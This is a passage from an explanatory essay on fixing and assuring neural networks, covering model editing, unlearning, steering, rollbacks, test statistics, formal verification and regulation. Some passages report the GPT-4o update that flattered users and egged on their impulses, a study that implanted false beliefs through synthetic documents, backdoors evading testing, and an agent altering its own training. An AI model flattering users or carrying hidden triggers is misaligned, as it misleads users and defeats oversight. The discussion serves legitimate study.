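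Their other test, in which they asked edited models whether a statement of the new fact was true or false, is more convincing. A Qwen model edited with MEMIT completed the original sentence correctly 93.4% of the time but judged the statement correctly only 37.3% of the time, which is worse than chance. The edit had changed which word the model produced after the name, but the model usually rejected the new fact when asked whether it was true.

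### How edits hold up in use

The usual way of testing an edit also makes it look better than it is. Suppose the model is asked who Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. In many studies, the test supplied "Horacio" before the model had to produce "Coppola", and cut the answer off at the right length, so it missed any later mistakes. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let the models write their own answers. Average success fell from about 96% in earlier reports to 38.5%, partly because two of the six methods did especially badly. ROME scored 58.5%, and the best result, 61.1%, came from a form of fine-tuning.

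Errors also build up when an owner makes one edit after another, as a maintainer would. In the same study, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, attribute the decline to weight drift. In their simplest worst case, 10,000 successive edits each try to raise a single weight by 1 above its original value. The next table shows how far the weight has moved by the end.

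| How the method treats earlier edits | Total change to the weight |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 5,000 |
| Makes each new edit smaller to protect them | about 8.8 |
| Also subtracts what they have already changed | just under 1 |

The last row gives the same result as making all the edits together from the original weights. On a Llama model, MEMIT and AlphaEdit without this subtraction broke down after about 2,000 edits, and so did the model's general language ability. With the subtraction, a Qwen model still gave the new answer for 91.3% of facts after 10,000 edits, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 72.5% after the first thousand edits to 70.5% after the last. This largely refutes the earlier belief that a long series of edits must ruin a model.

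It does not solve the other problems. The new answer appeared for only 49% of rephrased questions on that collection of facts, although it appeared for 84.5% on another. Answers about unrelated subjects matched the expected ones 8.8% of the time. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) shows that an unedited Llama model scores only 35.7% on about half of a similar test and zero on the rest, so the test itself accounts for much of the low score.

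Engineers can now estimate some side effects of an edit before making it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal activity for two facts and predicts that an edit to one will disturb the other more if the activity is similar. In tests on 1,000 pairs of facts, with three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between predicted and actual disturbance was about 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbances, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with randomly chosen facts. The method predicts how much an answer will change but can't predict the new answer. Still, it produces a list of facts to protect or test, which makes it the nearest thing in model editing to the impact analysis that programmers do before changing a line of code.

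Fine-tuning, a kind of retraining, seems to be the most successful way to change a fact in a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a Llama model with 70 billion weights treat various false claims as true, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Editing the weights with AlphaEdit seldom affected how the model did related tasks, such as writing the code for a smart oven. The comparison is slightly unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break each claim into many short sentences to use it. Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with as much ordinary web text, worked much better and did not require anyone to know where the fact was in the model. The model used the false temperature in related tasks and defended it when another model argued against it. Fine-tuning still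 often failed for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity.

### Removing knowledge or only suppressing it

An owner may want a network to lose information because somebody has asked for their personal data to be deleted or because the information is dangerous. Researchers call this unlearning. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), exact unlearning produces a model that nobody could distinguish from one retrained without the unwanted data. One way to achieve this is to divide the training data into parts and save copies of the model during training, so that only some of the training has to be repeated. Even that is too expensive for large language models, so their owners use approximate methods, many of which train the finished model further until it stops producing the unwanted material.

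A model can stop showing an ability that it still has. If the fruit grower raised the alarm's cut-off from 0.5 to 5, the alarm would never sound, but the network's output would still be 0 in warm air and 1 in a hard frost. Someone who tested only the alarm would conclude that the network could no longer detect frost.

*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers that were supposed to forget certain categories, examining the networks' internal activity as well as their answers. Most methods had only suppressed the information. The final step of the network no longer gave the forgotten answer, but earlier layers still carried what was needed to produce it. Retraining without the unwanted category didn't remove the information either when it started from a network already trained on general images. That result may reflect the test as much as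 the method, since features that help to recognise a cat also help with dogs and foxes, and an owner would want to keep those. It is more worrying if the purpose was to remove private information.

The same doubt applies to language models. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) argues that existing methods adjust a model's final output and leave harmful knowledge in other layers. It proposes finding the parts of the model that hold most of that knowledge and training them separately. Unlearning can also remove too much. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) searched for questions close to the removed topic and found substantial losses that standard tests had missed. A model could therefore pass the usual tests while still containing the dangerous information and having lost harmless information close to it.

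The information may also exist outside the weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, survey systems that look up documents, keep notes from earlier conversations or pass work to other agents. They conclude that testing the model alone can't show that the information is gone from the whole system, or that it won't return with a later update. The goblins came back in much the same way, through training data that already contained them.

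### Steering, and an agent inside the training run

Steering changes a network's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. In a common version, researchers record the activity for two sets of text, such as honest and dishonest answers, and calculate the average difference in activity between the sets. Adding some of this difference to the network's activity makes its answers more like one of the sets. Anthropic's swap of Texas for California in the Dallas question was a more precise change of this kind.

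As in the weather station, strengthening one pattern also disturbs the others that overlap with it. In a large model, the overlaps are smaller but far more numerous, so engineers have to try different strengths and watch for damage elsewhere. The original tendency is still in the weights and returns when engineers stop adding the pattern.

In November 2026, the company doubleAI described a more ambitious use of internal activity in *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* By its own account, it put an AI agent inside a network's training run. The agent reads the network's internal state to work out what the network is failing to learn, then changes the data, the training goal, the procedure that updates the weights or the architecture. Often it writes a small program and inserts it into the network as a new layer. One network had learned to carry out classical algorithms on inputs of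 certain sizes but failed on the sizes in between. The inserted programs raised its accuracy on those sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, the company had the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash work on itself, and its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%.

This is closer to a programmer's repair than ROME is, because the agent starts from a failure and looks for its cause. The new layers are also written code, so a person could read them, though doubleAI calls many of them "alien". But the agent intervenes while the network is still learning and can adapt to the change, so the owner of a finished network would have to resume training it. doubleAI calls the results early, and its figures measure only how much the chosen tasks improved. A maintainer would also need to know what got worse. The company mentions other recent work in which coding agents edit weights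 directly. If agents become good at this, they could make repairs that no person could.

### Instructions, blocks and earlier versions

The quickest patch for a language model is a system instruction, which is text that the company places before every conversation. OpenAI used one against the goblins. An instruction can work better than editing the weights when the goal is to change a fact. Cohen and colleagues found that stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results when they tested the model on the fact's consequences. Slocum and colleagues found that instructions also influenced related tasks, but the effect often disappeared when the researchers challenged the model or told it to answer from common sense. The old fact was still in the weights, and a determined user could bring it back.

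A company can also put a filter after the network to block certain outputs, whatever the input. Google did this with the image labels in its Photos app. In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google stopped the app from giving any picture that label and promised to fix the problem, according to a 2023 New York Times article in the AI Incident Database.

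WIRED later tested the app with pictures of animals. According to an account in the same database, the app found baboons, gibbons and marmosets but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It could find capuchin monkeys if the user left out the word "monkey". Google confirmed that it was still blocking several of these words. By 2018 it was promising "longer-term fixes" but gave no date, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. In May 2023, PetaPixel reported in *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* that the app still couldn't find gorillas.

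The block reliably prevented the offensive label and removed a feature that few people would miss. It didn't change the weights, so the network could still confuse the same pictures internally. Google may well have retrained or replaced the network, and a newer one might not make the mistake. Users can't tell, because the app hides the label even when it is correct. Google could check by looking at the network's unfiltered output, but outsiders can only see that the company still didn't trust the network enough to remove the block eight years later.

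Rolling back replaces the faulty weights with those of an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

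OpenAI tested the update before release. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and the company went ahead. Afterwards it suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

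The rollback removed the new fault without anyone having to confirm this diagnosis, but it also removed whatever the update had improved. With written code, a programmer can often undo one change and keep the others, but OpenAI had combined several changes in a single set of weights and had to withdraw them all. The earlier version also had some flattery. OpenAI called it "more balanced", and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would also change its training and system instructions. It needed tests for flattery to tell whether those changes had worked, and it then began adding them to its release process.

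### How close these repairs come to editing code

None of these methods does everything a programmer expects of a repair. The table compares them on finding the cause, changing only that, and predicting the effect.

| Repair | Finds the cause | Changes only that | Effect is predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model editing | Rarely; edits also work where tracing does not find the fact | Partly; few weights change, but other facts shift | Partly; engineers can rank the facts most at risk |
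| Unlearning | Partly; some methods look for the parts involved | No; nearby knowledge suffers | Poorly; tests can miss what remains |
| Steering | Partly; it finds activity that accompanies the behaviour | No; patterns overlap | Mostly by trial |
| System instruction | No | No; it can affect any answer | Partly; it can fail under pressure |
| Blocked output | No | Yes, for the blocked label | Yes |
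| Earlier version | No | No; the whole update goes | Largely, from past use |

Model editing comes closest to maintenance by inspection, because an engineer chooses which weights to change and can partly predict the side effects. But the engineer still has to ask the edited model many questions to find out whether the fact has changed across different wordings. The most predictable repairs, blocking an output and restoring an earlier version, require no understanding of the network. Google's engineers could be sure what their block would do because it was ordinary code.

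## Grounds for accepting a component nobody can read

An owner who can't read a network still has to decide whether to put it into service, and decide again after every repair. Testing is the obvious substitute for reading. The owner can also prove mathematically that the network has a certain property, monitor the network in use, keep an independent fallback ready, or limit what the network can do.

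### How much testing can show

Suppose a network passes *n* tests without a failure. Its true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because the tests may have missed the failures by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually stop believing in luck when its chance falls below 5%, so the largest failure rate still worth considering is the solution of

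(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. That makes *np* about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Tests passed with no failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

For a network that sorts a company's email, 3,000 tests may be plenty, but airliner engineers aim for less than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running day and night would need 34 years, during which nobody could change the software. A single failure in n hours of testing would raise the bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, and the testing required to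 4.7 billion hours.

The same arithmetic applies to written code, but programmers can learn more from each test by reading the code. The written frost alarm only compares the temperature with 2.5, so a reader who has tested it at 2.4 and 2.6 degrees has good reason to expect the right result at −11.3. Without reading the program, nobody can be sure which untested inputs it treats like the tested ones.

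The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. Three thousand pictures of stop signs, all taken on one sunny afternoon, are closer to one test than to 3,000. Deliberate attacks also break the assumption. A network with a backdoor could pass 3 million ordinary tests if none of them contained the trigger, then fail every time an attacker used it.

### Getting the answer right every time

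A language model may answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next, because it normally picks its words partly at random. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

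The best five models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four questions. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole families.

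If every try failed independently, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen tries right about 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because failures cluster on certain questions. Averaged over the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. An engineer who runs each test once will catch every consistent failure but miss many of the intermittent ones.

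Testing one example of each kind of task is not enough. The top 12 models were tested on families of four similar questions. In 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed at all, depending on the model, it had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly on every attempt. A programmer who had tested three similar cases in written code would normally feel safe about the fourth.

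Letting a model reason longer before answering makes it more consistent, at least on text. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the family score on mathematical and algorithmic questions rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. On questions about images, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

These figures probably overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered wrong. They also don't show that people would do better. Individual testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had kept only families whose original question at least three of four testers solved. But an owner who wants to use a model in an automatic process, where nobody checks each answer, needs the lower figure rather than the headline accuracy.

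### What a change does to old evidence

Suppose a payroll program has one module that calculates tax and another that prints payslips. The program has calculated tax correctly for ten years, and a programmer now changes the font on the payslips. The ten years still count as evidence about the tax module, because its code hasn't changed and a reader can check that the printing module receives its results without altering them. The programmer tests the new payslips thoroughly and reruns the old tax tests as a precaution.

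This reasoning depends on how well the modules are separated. If the printing module also rounds the tax figures and saves them for next month, changing it could affect the tax. Programmers often get such dependencies wrong, but they can look for them in the code.

Retraining a network changes weights it uses for many or all inputs, so evidence about the old version may no longer apply. If the old version ran for 3 million hours without a failure, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below one per million hours, but the retrained version hasn't run for any hours yet. Its owner can reasonably expect it to behave like the old one on average, but can't assume it will still handle any particular case correctly, because of negative flips.

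If a network is allowed to be wrong one time in a hundred, its owner can run a few thousand saved cases through a retrained version and find out within minutes whether it is about as good as the old one. Checking is much harder where failures must be very rare. Suppose retraining raises the failure rate from one per million hours to one per hundred thousand. A month of continuous testing is only about 730 hours, so it would almost certainly not reveal the increase.

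An owner can recover some of the lost experience by running the new version alongside the old one on the same live inputs, without acting on the new version's outputs. This works well for a network that reads scans but less well for one that drives a car. If the new version would have braked and the old one didn't, the inputs that follow are no longer those the new version would have received.

### Proving a property of a network

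A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose the fruit grower wants a guarantee that the trained frost alarm sounds at every temperature t from −5 to 1 degree. The network computes relu(3 − t) − relu(2 − t), and the alarm sounds when the result is above 0.5.

A verification program might first work out the range of each unit. Over these temperatures, the first unit's output lies between 2 and 8 and the second's between 1 and 7. Combining the extremes puts the difference between −5 and 7, a range too wide to prove that the alarm sounds. It includes cases where the first unit is at its lowest while the second is at its highest, which can't happen because both depend on the same temperature. The program rules these cases out by keeping track of the formulas. Both units are active throughout the range, so the output is (3 − t) − (2 − t) = 1. The alarm therefore sounds at every one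 of these temperatures, including the infinitely many that nobody will test.

Between 2 and 4 degrees, the proof takes more work. The first unit switches off at 3, so the program has to treat the temperatures on each side of 3 as separate cases. Each unit that might switch can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

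*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that delays splitting a unit into cases until necessary and often avoids it entirely. This let the researchers verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Their test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 small networks to approximate a large table of advice that engineers had calculated in advance.

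Each of the 45 networks has 300 units and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs describe the two aircraft, for example the distance between them and their speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible instructions, and the system gives the instruction with the lowest score. Researchers wrote down ten properties the networks should have. One is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that the way is clear. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 claims to prove or refute. At first, checking a claim took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. A competition in 2026 allowed 116 seconds for each claim.

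These proofs are strong evidence, but only about the ten properties. A network could satisfy all ten and still recommend an unnecessarily sharp turn in some other encounter. ACAS Xu is also unusually suited to this method because its five inputs have plain physical meanings, so an engineer can state a dangerous situation as a range of numbers. Nobody can do that for pedestrians in a photograph, because it would require defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Proofs about image networks therefore usually show only that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture won't change the label.

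Verification methods have improved a great deal. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network had 138 million weights, but the organisers posed only 18 problems about it, and some of those allowed changes to just one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to verify. The competition's two image transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, because the researchers who proposed them deliberately made them shallow and narrow. A language model with 200 billion weights is over a million times larger than either.

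Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may still fall well short of a full guarantee. One of the competition's networks, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, was right on about 57% of ordinary pictures. For 35% of pictures, the researchers could prove that it would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 3% of its range. A network that is wrong on four pictures in ten is no use to most owners, regardless of how much they can prove about it.

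The verification programs have bugs too. The winner gave one wrong or unsupported answer. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94, and an early version of Agate gave 955. When a program reports that a network breaks a property, it must supply an input that demonstrates this, and the organisers can run the network on that input. They have no equally simple check when a program reports that a property holds. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network proved to stay just within a limit may still cross it in practice.

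Vibecheck, the second-place program, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people make by directing an AI system instead of writing the code themselves. The competition tested it the same way as the others. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every program to output its proof so that another program can check it. It would then matter much less who or what wrote the verification program.

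### Proofs that few people read

Mathematicians already work this way with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A proof may run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and an AI system may have written all of them. The kernel is far smaller. Specialists can read it, and programmers have written independent checkers to compare with it. Kelly and colleagues cite a formalization in Lean of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, as an example of what AI models can now do.

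People do still have to read what the proof claims to prove. For the frost alarm, a claim could take one line:

`∀ t : ℝ, t ≤ 2 → max (3 - t) 0 - max (2 - t) 0 = 1`

In words, the network's output is 1 at every temperature of 2 degrees or below. If somebody had typed −200 instead of 2, Lean would still accept the proof, but the guarantee would be useless to a fruit grower. Many mathematicians know the statement of a famous theorem and can compare it with the Lean version. But the definitions behind the statement can be long, and a mistake in one could make the theorem easier to prove than it looks.

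Hardly anybody reads a large checked proof or a large network, but the proof can be trusted without being read. Once the kernel has accepted it, the theorem holds, however clumsy or baffling the proof is. Most of what people want from a network can't be checked this way. "This network translates Finnish into English correctly" isn't a mathematical claim, so a checker can't confirm it. Where a property can be proved, the owner can run the verification program again after retraining, and if it succeeds the guarantee is as strong as before, whereas ten years of experience in service would take another ten years to repeat.

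### Monitoring, fallbacks and limits

Monitoring can reveal failures that testing missed, provided somebody learns the right answer. A prediction of tomorrow's temperature can be checked the next day. When a network looks for tumours, the next examination usually reveals a false alarm, but a missed tumour may go unnoticed for a year, and the doctors may never connect it with the scan. Monitoring can also show that the inputs have changed, for instance because a hospital has bought a different scanner, before anyone knows whether the outputs have become worse. Because monitoring can't undo a failure, it is a good safeguard only where each failure is small, and not where the first could kill people.

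An independent fallback can make up for much of a network's unreliability. If a network and its backup each fail once in 1,000 cases, both fail only once in a million, as long as their failures are unrelated. If one in ten of the network's failures occurs in conditions that also defeat the backup, both fail once in 10,000 cases, which is a hundred times as often. The system also needs a way to detect that the network has failed and switch to the backup.

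A second network may be a less independent backup than it appears. In one family of spatial questions that Kelly and colleagues describe, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but the other three wrong in only 11 of 324. The models came from three competing companies, so buying the backup from a different supplier would not have helped much.

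Across 19 categories of question, those that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models. Human testers had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but were good at counting objects in pictures, where the models were weak. A person is therefore a more independent check than another model, at least on questions like these. But a person who has watched a network give the right answer 500 times may stop checking carefully.

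The most dependable protection is a limit in ordinary code. Suppose a network decides how much power to send to the heaters in the grower's orchard, and one line of code stands between them:

`power = min(network_output, 2000)`

A programmer can see from this line that the heaters will never receive more than 2,000 watts, whatever the network's weights are and however often somebody retrains it. The limit does not improve the network's decisions, so the network could still leave the heaters off during a frost. A second line setting a minimum would prevent that but waste electricity on warm nights. Limits work best when some simple action is always safe, such as stopping a conveyor belt or passing a case to a person, but an aircraft in flight has no such action.

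### Aircraft

Aviation has the strictest rules for written code. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on airliners, developers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and must remove or justify any code that serves none. Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours, so the standard instead requires much more thorough development and checking for the most critical software.

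No weight in a network exists because of one particular requirement, so this method does not work for networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, proposed an alternative called "learning assurance". According to Aviation Today (2021), the agency wanted to shift attention to whether the training and test data are correct and complete, and to how the network learned from them. EASA said the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample would perform well enough on data it had never seen.

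Much of the approach depends on defining the conditions in which a network may operate, such as a range of altitudes, speeds and weather. Developers can then test whether their data covers those conditions, and the aircraft can stop using the network outside them. EASA's guidelines require these definitions but don't explain in detail how to write them, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method.

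In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how much human involvement they retain. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems may decide or act under a person's oversight, and level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. For each use, the agency wants to know the system's purpose and limits, where its data came from, how it performs in unusual conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance. It also wants a realistic plan for alerting the human user and letting them take over, and warns that just putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

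EASA had not turned this into final rules by September 2026. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. The agency's June 2026 draft guidance discusses level 3, including operations with no human user present, but it is exploratory. Industry is writing its own process standard, ED-324, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025.

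EASA is therefore preparing to accept, first, networks that advise or act under supervision, within stated conditions, with a crew or controller who can do the job without them. One system shown at the agency's conference in Cologne helps pilots compare their options in an emergency or other difficult situation, and its maker stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions. The fallback is the pilot's ordinary instruments and procedures, which are useful only if pilots stay in practice with them.

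EASA also makes an exception that fits the Lean example. A company may use an AI tool in safety work without formally qualifying it, provided somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the company relies on the outputs without this check, it must qualify the tool in proportion to the risk.

### Medical devices

Medical regulators already allow neural networks in medical devices and now have to regulate how companies repair them. In the United States, a company normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device that contains a network, and a significant change may require a new application. This process is poorly suited to a product that its maker wants to retrain every few months. A company can ask for approval of future changes in advance under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

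Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: a description of the intended changes, an explanation of how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, a company whose network detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and promise to release the result only if it finds at least 90% of the strokes in a separate set of scans from both the old and new machines. The company would also explain how retraining might make the network worse, such as by causing more false alarms, and what it would do about that.

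Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Duties on labelling and quality control still apply, and some modifications will still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Turning a stroke detector into a tumour detector would presumably require one. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not binding law, but a company that ignores it will probably have a harder time getting approval.

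Under this arrangement, evidence from earlier versions is not assumed to apply to the new one. The FDA asks the company for a new test that both sides agree on before seeing the results, rather than an explanation of which weights changed. Agreeing in advance makes it harder for the company to pick a flattering test. The agreed measure still has to be a good one. For instance, a minimum detection rate would not reveal negative flips, so the plan should also call for a case-by-case comparison with the old version.

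For many devices the fallback is a doctor who looks at the same scan, but some devices work without one. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the picture. In a study of 900 patients it detected about 87% of the cases it was meant to find and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients. Missing one case in eight would be unacceptable in a collision-avoidance system, but it is tolerable here because the disease usually develops slowly, many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, and the device only determines whether a patient should see an eye specialist or come back in 12 months. The specialist can correct a false alarm, and the next test offers a second chance to find a missed case.

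### Weather forecasts

Weather services rely more than aviation does on trained networks for their main product, and their circumstances make this easier. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies many national weather services, put a trained model called AIFS into regular operation. The centre kept running its physical model, which calculates the air's future movement and temperature from equations that programmers wrote into code. National services receive both sets of forecasts, and human forecasters decide which warnings to issue.

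The centre could compare the network with the physical model without understanding the network's weights, by running both on the same days and checking which came closer to the weather that followed. New forecasts constantly provide such tests, but many of the tests are not independent. A thousand weather stations under the same storm do not provide a thousand independent tests, and a region may have only a handful of severe storms in a year. By the 3/n rule, a network that handled 30 severe storms without a serious failure could still have a failure rate as high as one in ten. A model trained on past weather also has few examples of the most extreme events to learn from. These are good reasons to keep the physical model even if the network is better on most days.

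The physical model is a legible fallback, since meteorologists can find the part that handles snow, read it and correct it. But it is not fully independent of AIFS. AIFS learned from decades of past weather that the centre had reconstructed by combining observations with a physical model. Both models also start each new forecast from an estimate of the current weather that the centre makes in much the same way, so a bad estimate can spoil both forecasts. The centre could switch off AIFS and still produce a forecast, but before switching off the physical model it would have to find another source for the data that AIFS starts from.

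## Whether unread AI-written code resembles weights

Programmers can test, monitor and limit a written program in the same ways as a network, whether or not anyone has read its code. In 2026 François Chollet, creator of the neural-network library Keras, argued that sufficiently advanced agentic coding is essentially machine learning. In his account, people set a goal, coding agents search for a program that meets it, and people deploy the result "without ever inspecting its internal logic", just as they ignore the individual weights of a network. The note *Inspectable substrate, not supervision, defeats the blackbox problem* reports his argument and replies to it.

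### Agentic coding as a kind of training

Chollet's comparison matches each part of training to a part of agentic coding.

| Training a network | Agentic coding |
|---|---|
| Examples or rewards set the goal | A specification and tests set the goal |
| The training procedure adjusts the weights | Agents write and change the code |
| Training ends when the score is good enough | Agents stop when the tests pass |
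| The owner deploys weights that nobody has read | The owner deploys code that nobody has read |

He expects the usual faults of machine learning to follow. One is overfitting, in which a program fits its examples so closely that it does badly on anything else. Another is the Clever Hans shortcut, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner's reactions. He also lists data leakage, where information about the final test gets into the training, and concept drift, where the world changes after training ends.

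Suppose the fruit grower asks a coding agent for a new frost alarm and supplies tests at 5, 3, 2, 1 and −5 degrees. This line passes all five:

`if temperature in (2, 1, -5): sound_alarm()`

At 0 degrees the alarm stays silent. A good agent is unlikely to make such a crude mistake, but a subtler version would be easy to miss in half a million lines. The grower could guard against it by keeping some tests hidden from the agent, which is also how engineers check a network.

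The table makes the two kinds of search look more alike than they are. Training adjusts huge numbers of weights by tiny amounts, while an agent edits some lines, usually for a reason it can state, and leaves the rest unchanged.

### What programmers can do with code they have not read

According to the note, Chollet's comparison fails because code is a different kind of thing from weights. A person or an AI system can compare two versions of a program line by line, test one function separately, review a change before accepting it, or undo that change later. Anyone who opened the file with the bad frost alarm would see the list of three temperatures.

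Some of the remedies the note proposes work just as well on networks, so they don't support its argument. Engineers can test a network more broadly, keep some tests hidden from training, and rerun them all after every update. Nobody can write a test for a single weight, as the note points out, but people can test the whole network and go back to an earlier version of it. The difference is that programmers can test and revert one part of a program, whereas OpenAI had to withdraw an entire update to remove the flattery from GPT-4o.

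The reply applies to both human and AI reviewers, so long as the material can be inspected. AI review is already common. More than 12,000 organisations have GitHub's Copilot check every proposed change automatically, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. An AI reviewer that finds a fault in code can point to the line, and a person can check that line without reading the rest. A report that the code has no faults is harder to check, and the same is true for a network.

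But if neither a person nor an AI system reads the code before release, its readability doesn't benefit the owner until something goes wrong.

### A scheduling rule found by search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve fits Chollet's description closely, yet one of its best-known results is very easy to read. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people supply a starting program and code that scores any candidate. Language models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new program and stores the results in a database. It then shows the models some of the earlier programs when asking for the next changes.

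Google used an early version to improve the way it assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if most of its processors are idle, so that capacity goes to waste. Google's scheduling software, Borg, gives each suitable machine a score and prefers the highest. AlphaEvolve found a new scoring rule, which takes up seven lines of code and amounts to

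score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The table shows the scores for a job that needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 processors, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 8 processors, 160 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

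The sum of the formula's last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule avoids machines on which a job would take a much larger share of one free resource than of the other. On the third machine, the job would take half the free processors but only a tenth of the free memory, and much of the remaining memory might later go unused.

A reader can also find possible faults. The formula divides by both *c* and *m*, so a job that needed no memory would make the program fail. An engineer can check whether such jobs exist. The code also calls *c* and *m* "residuals", which is slightly misleading because the word suggests what would be left over, while they measure what the job would use.

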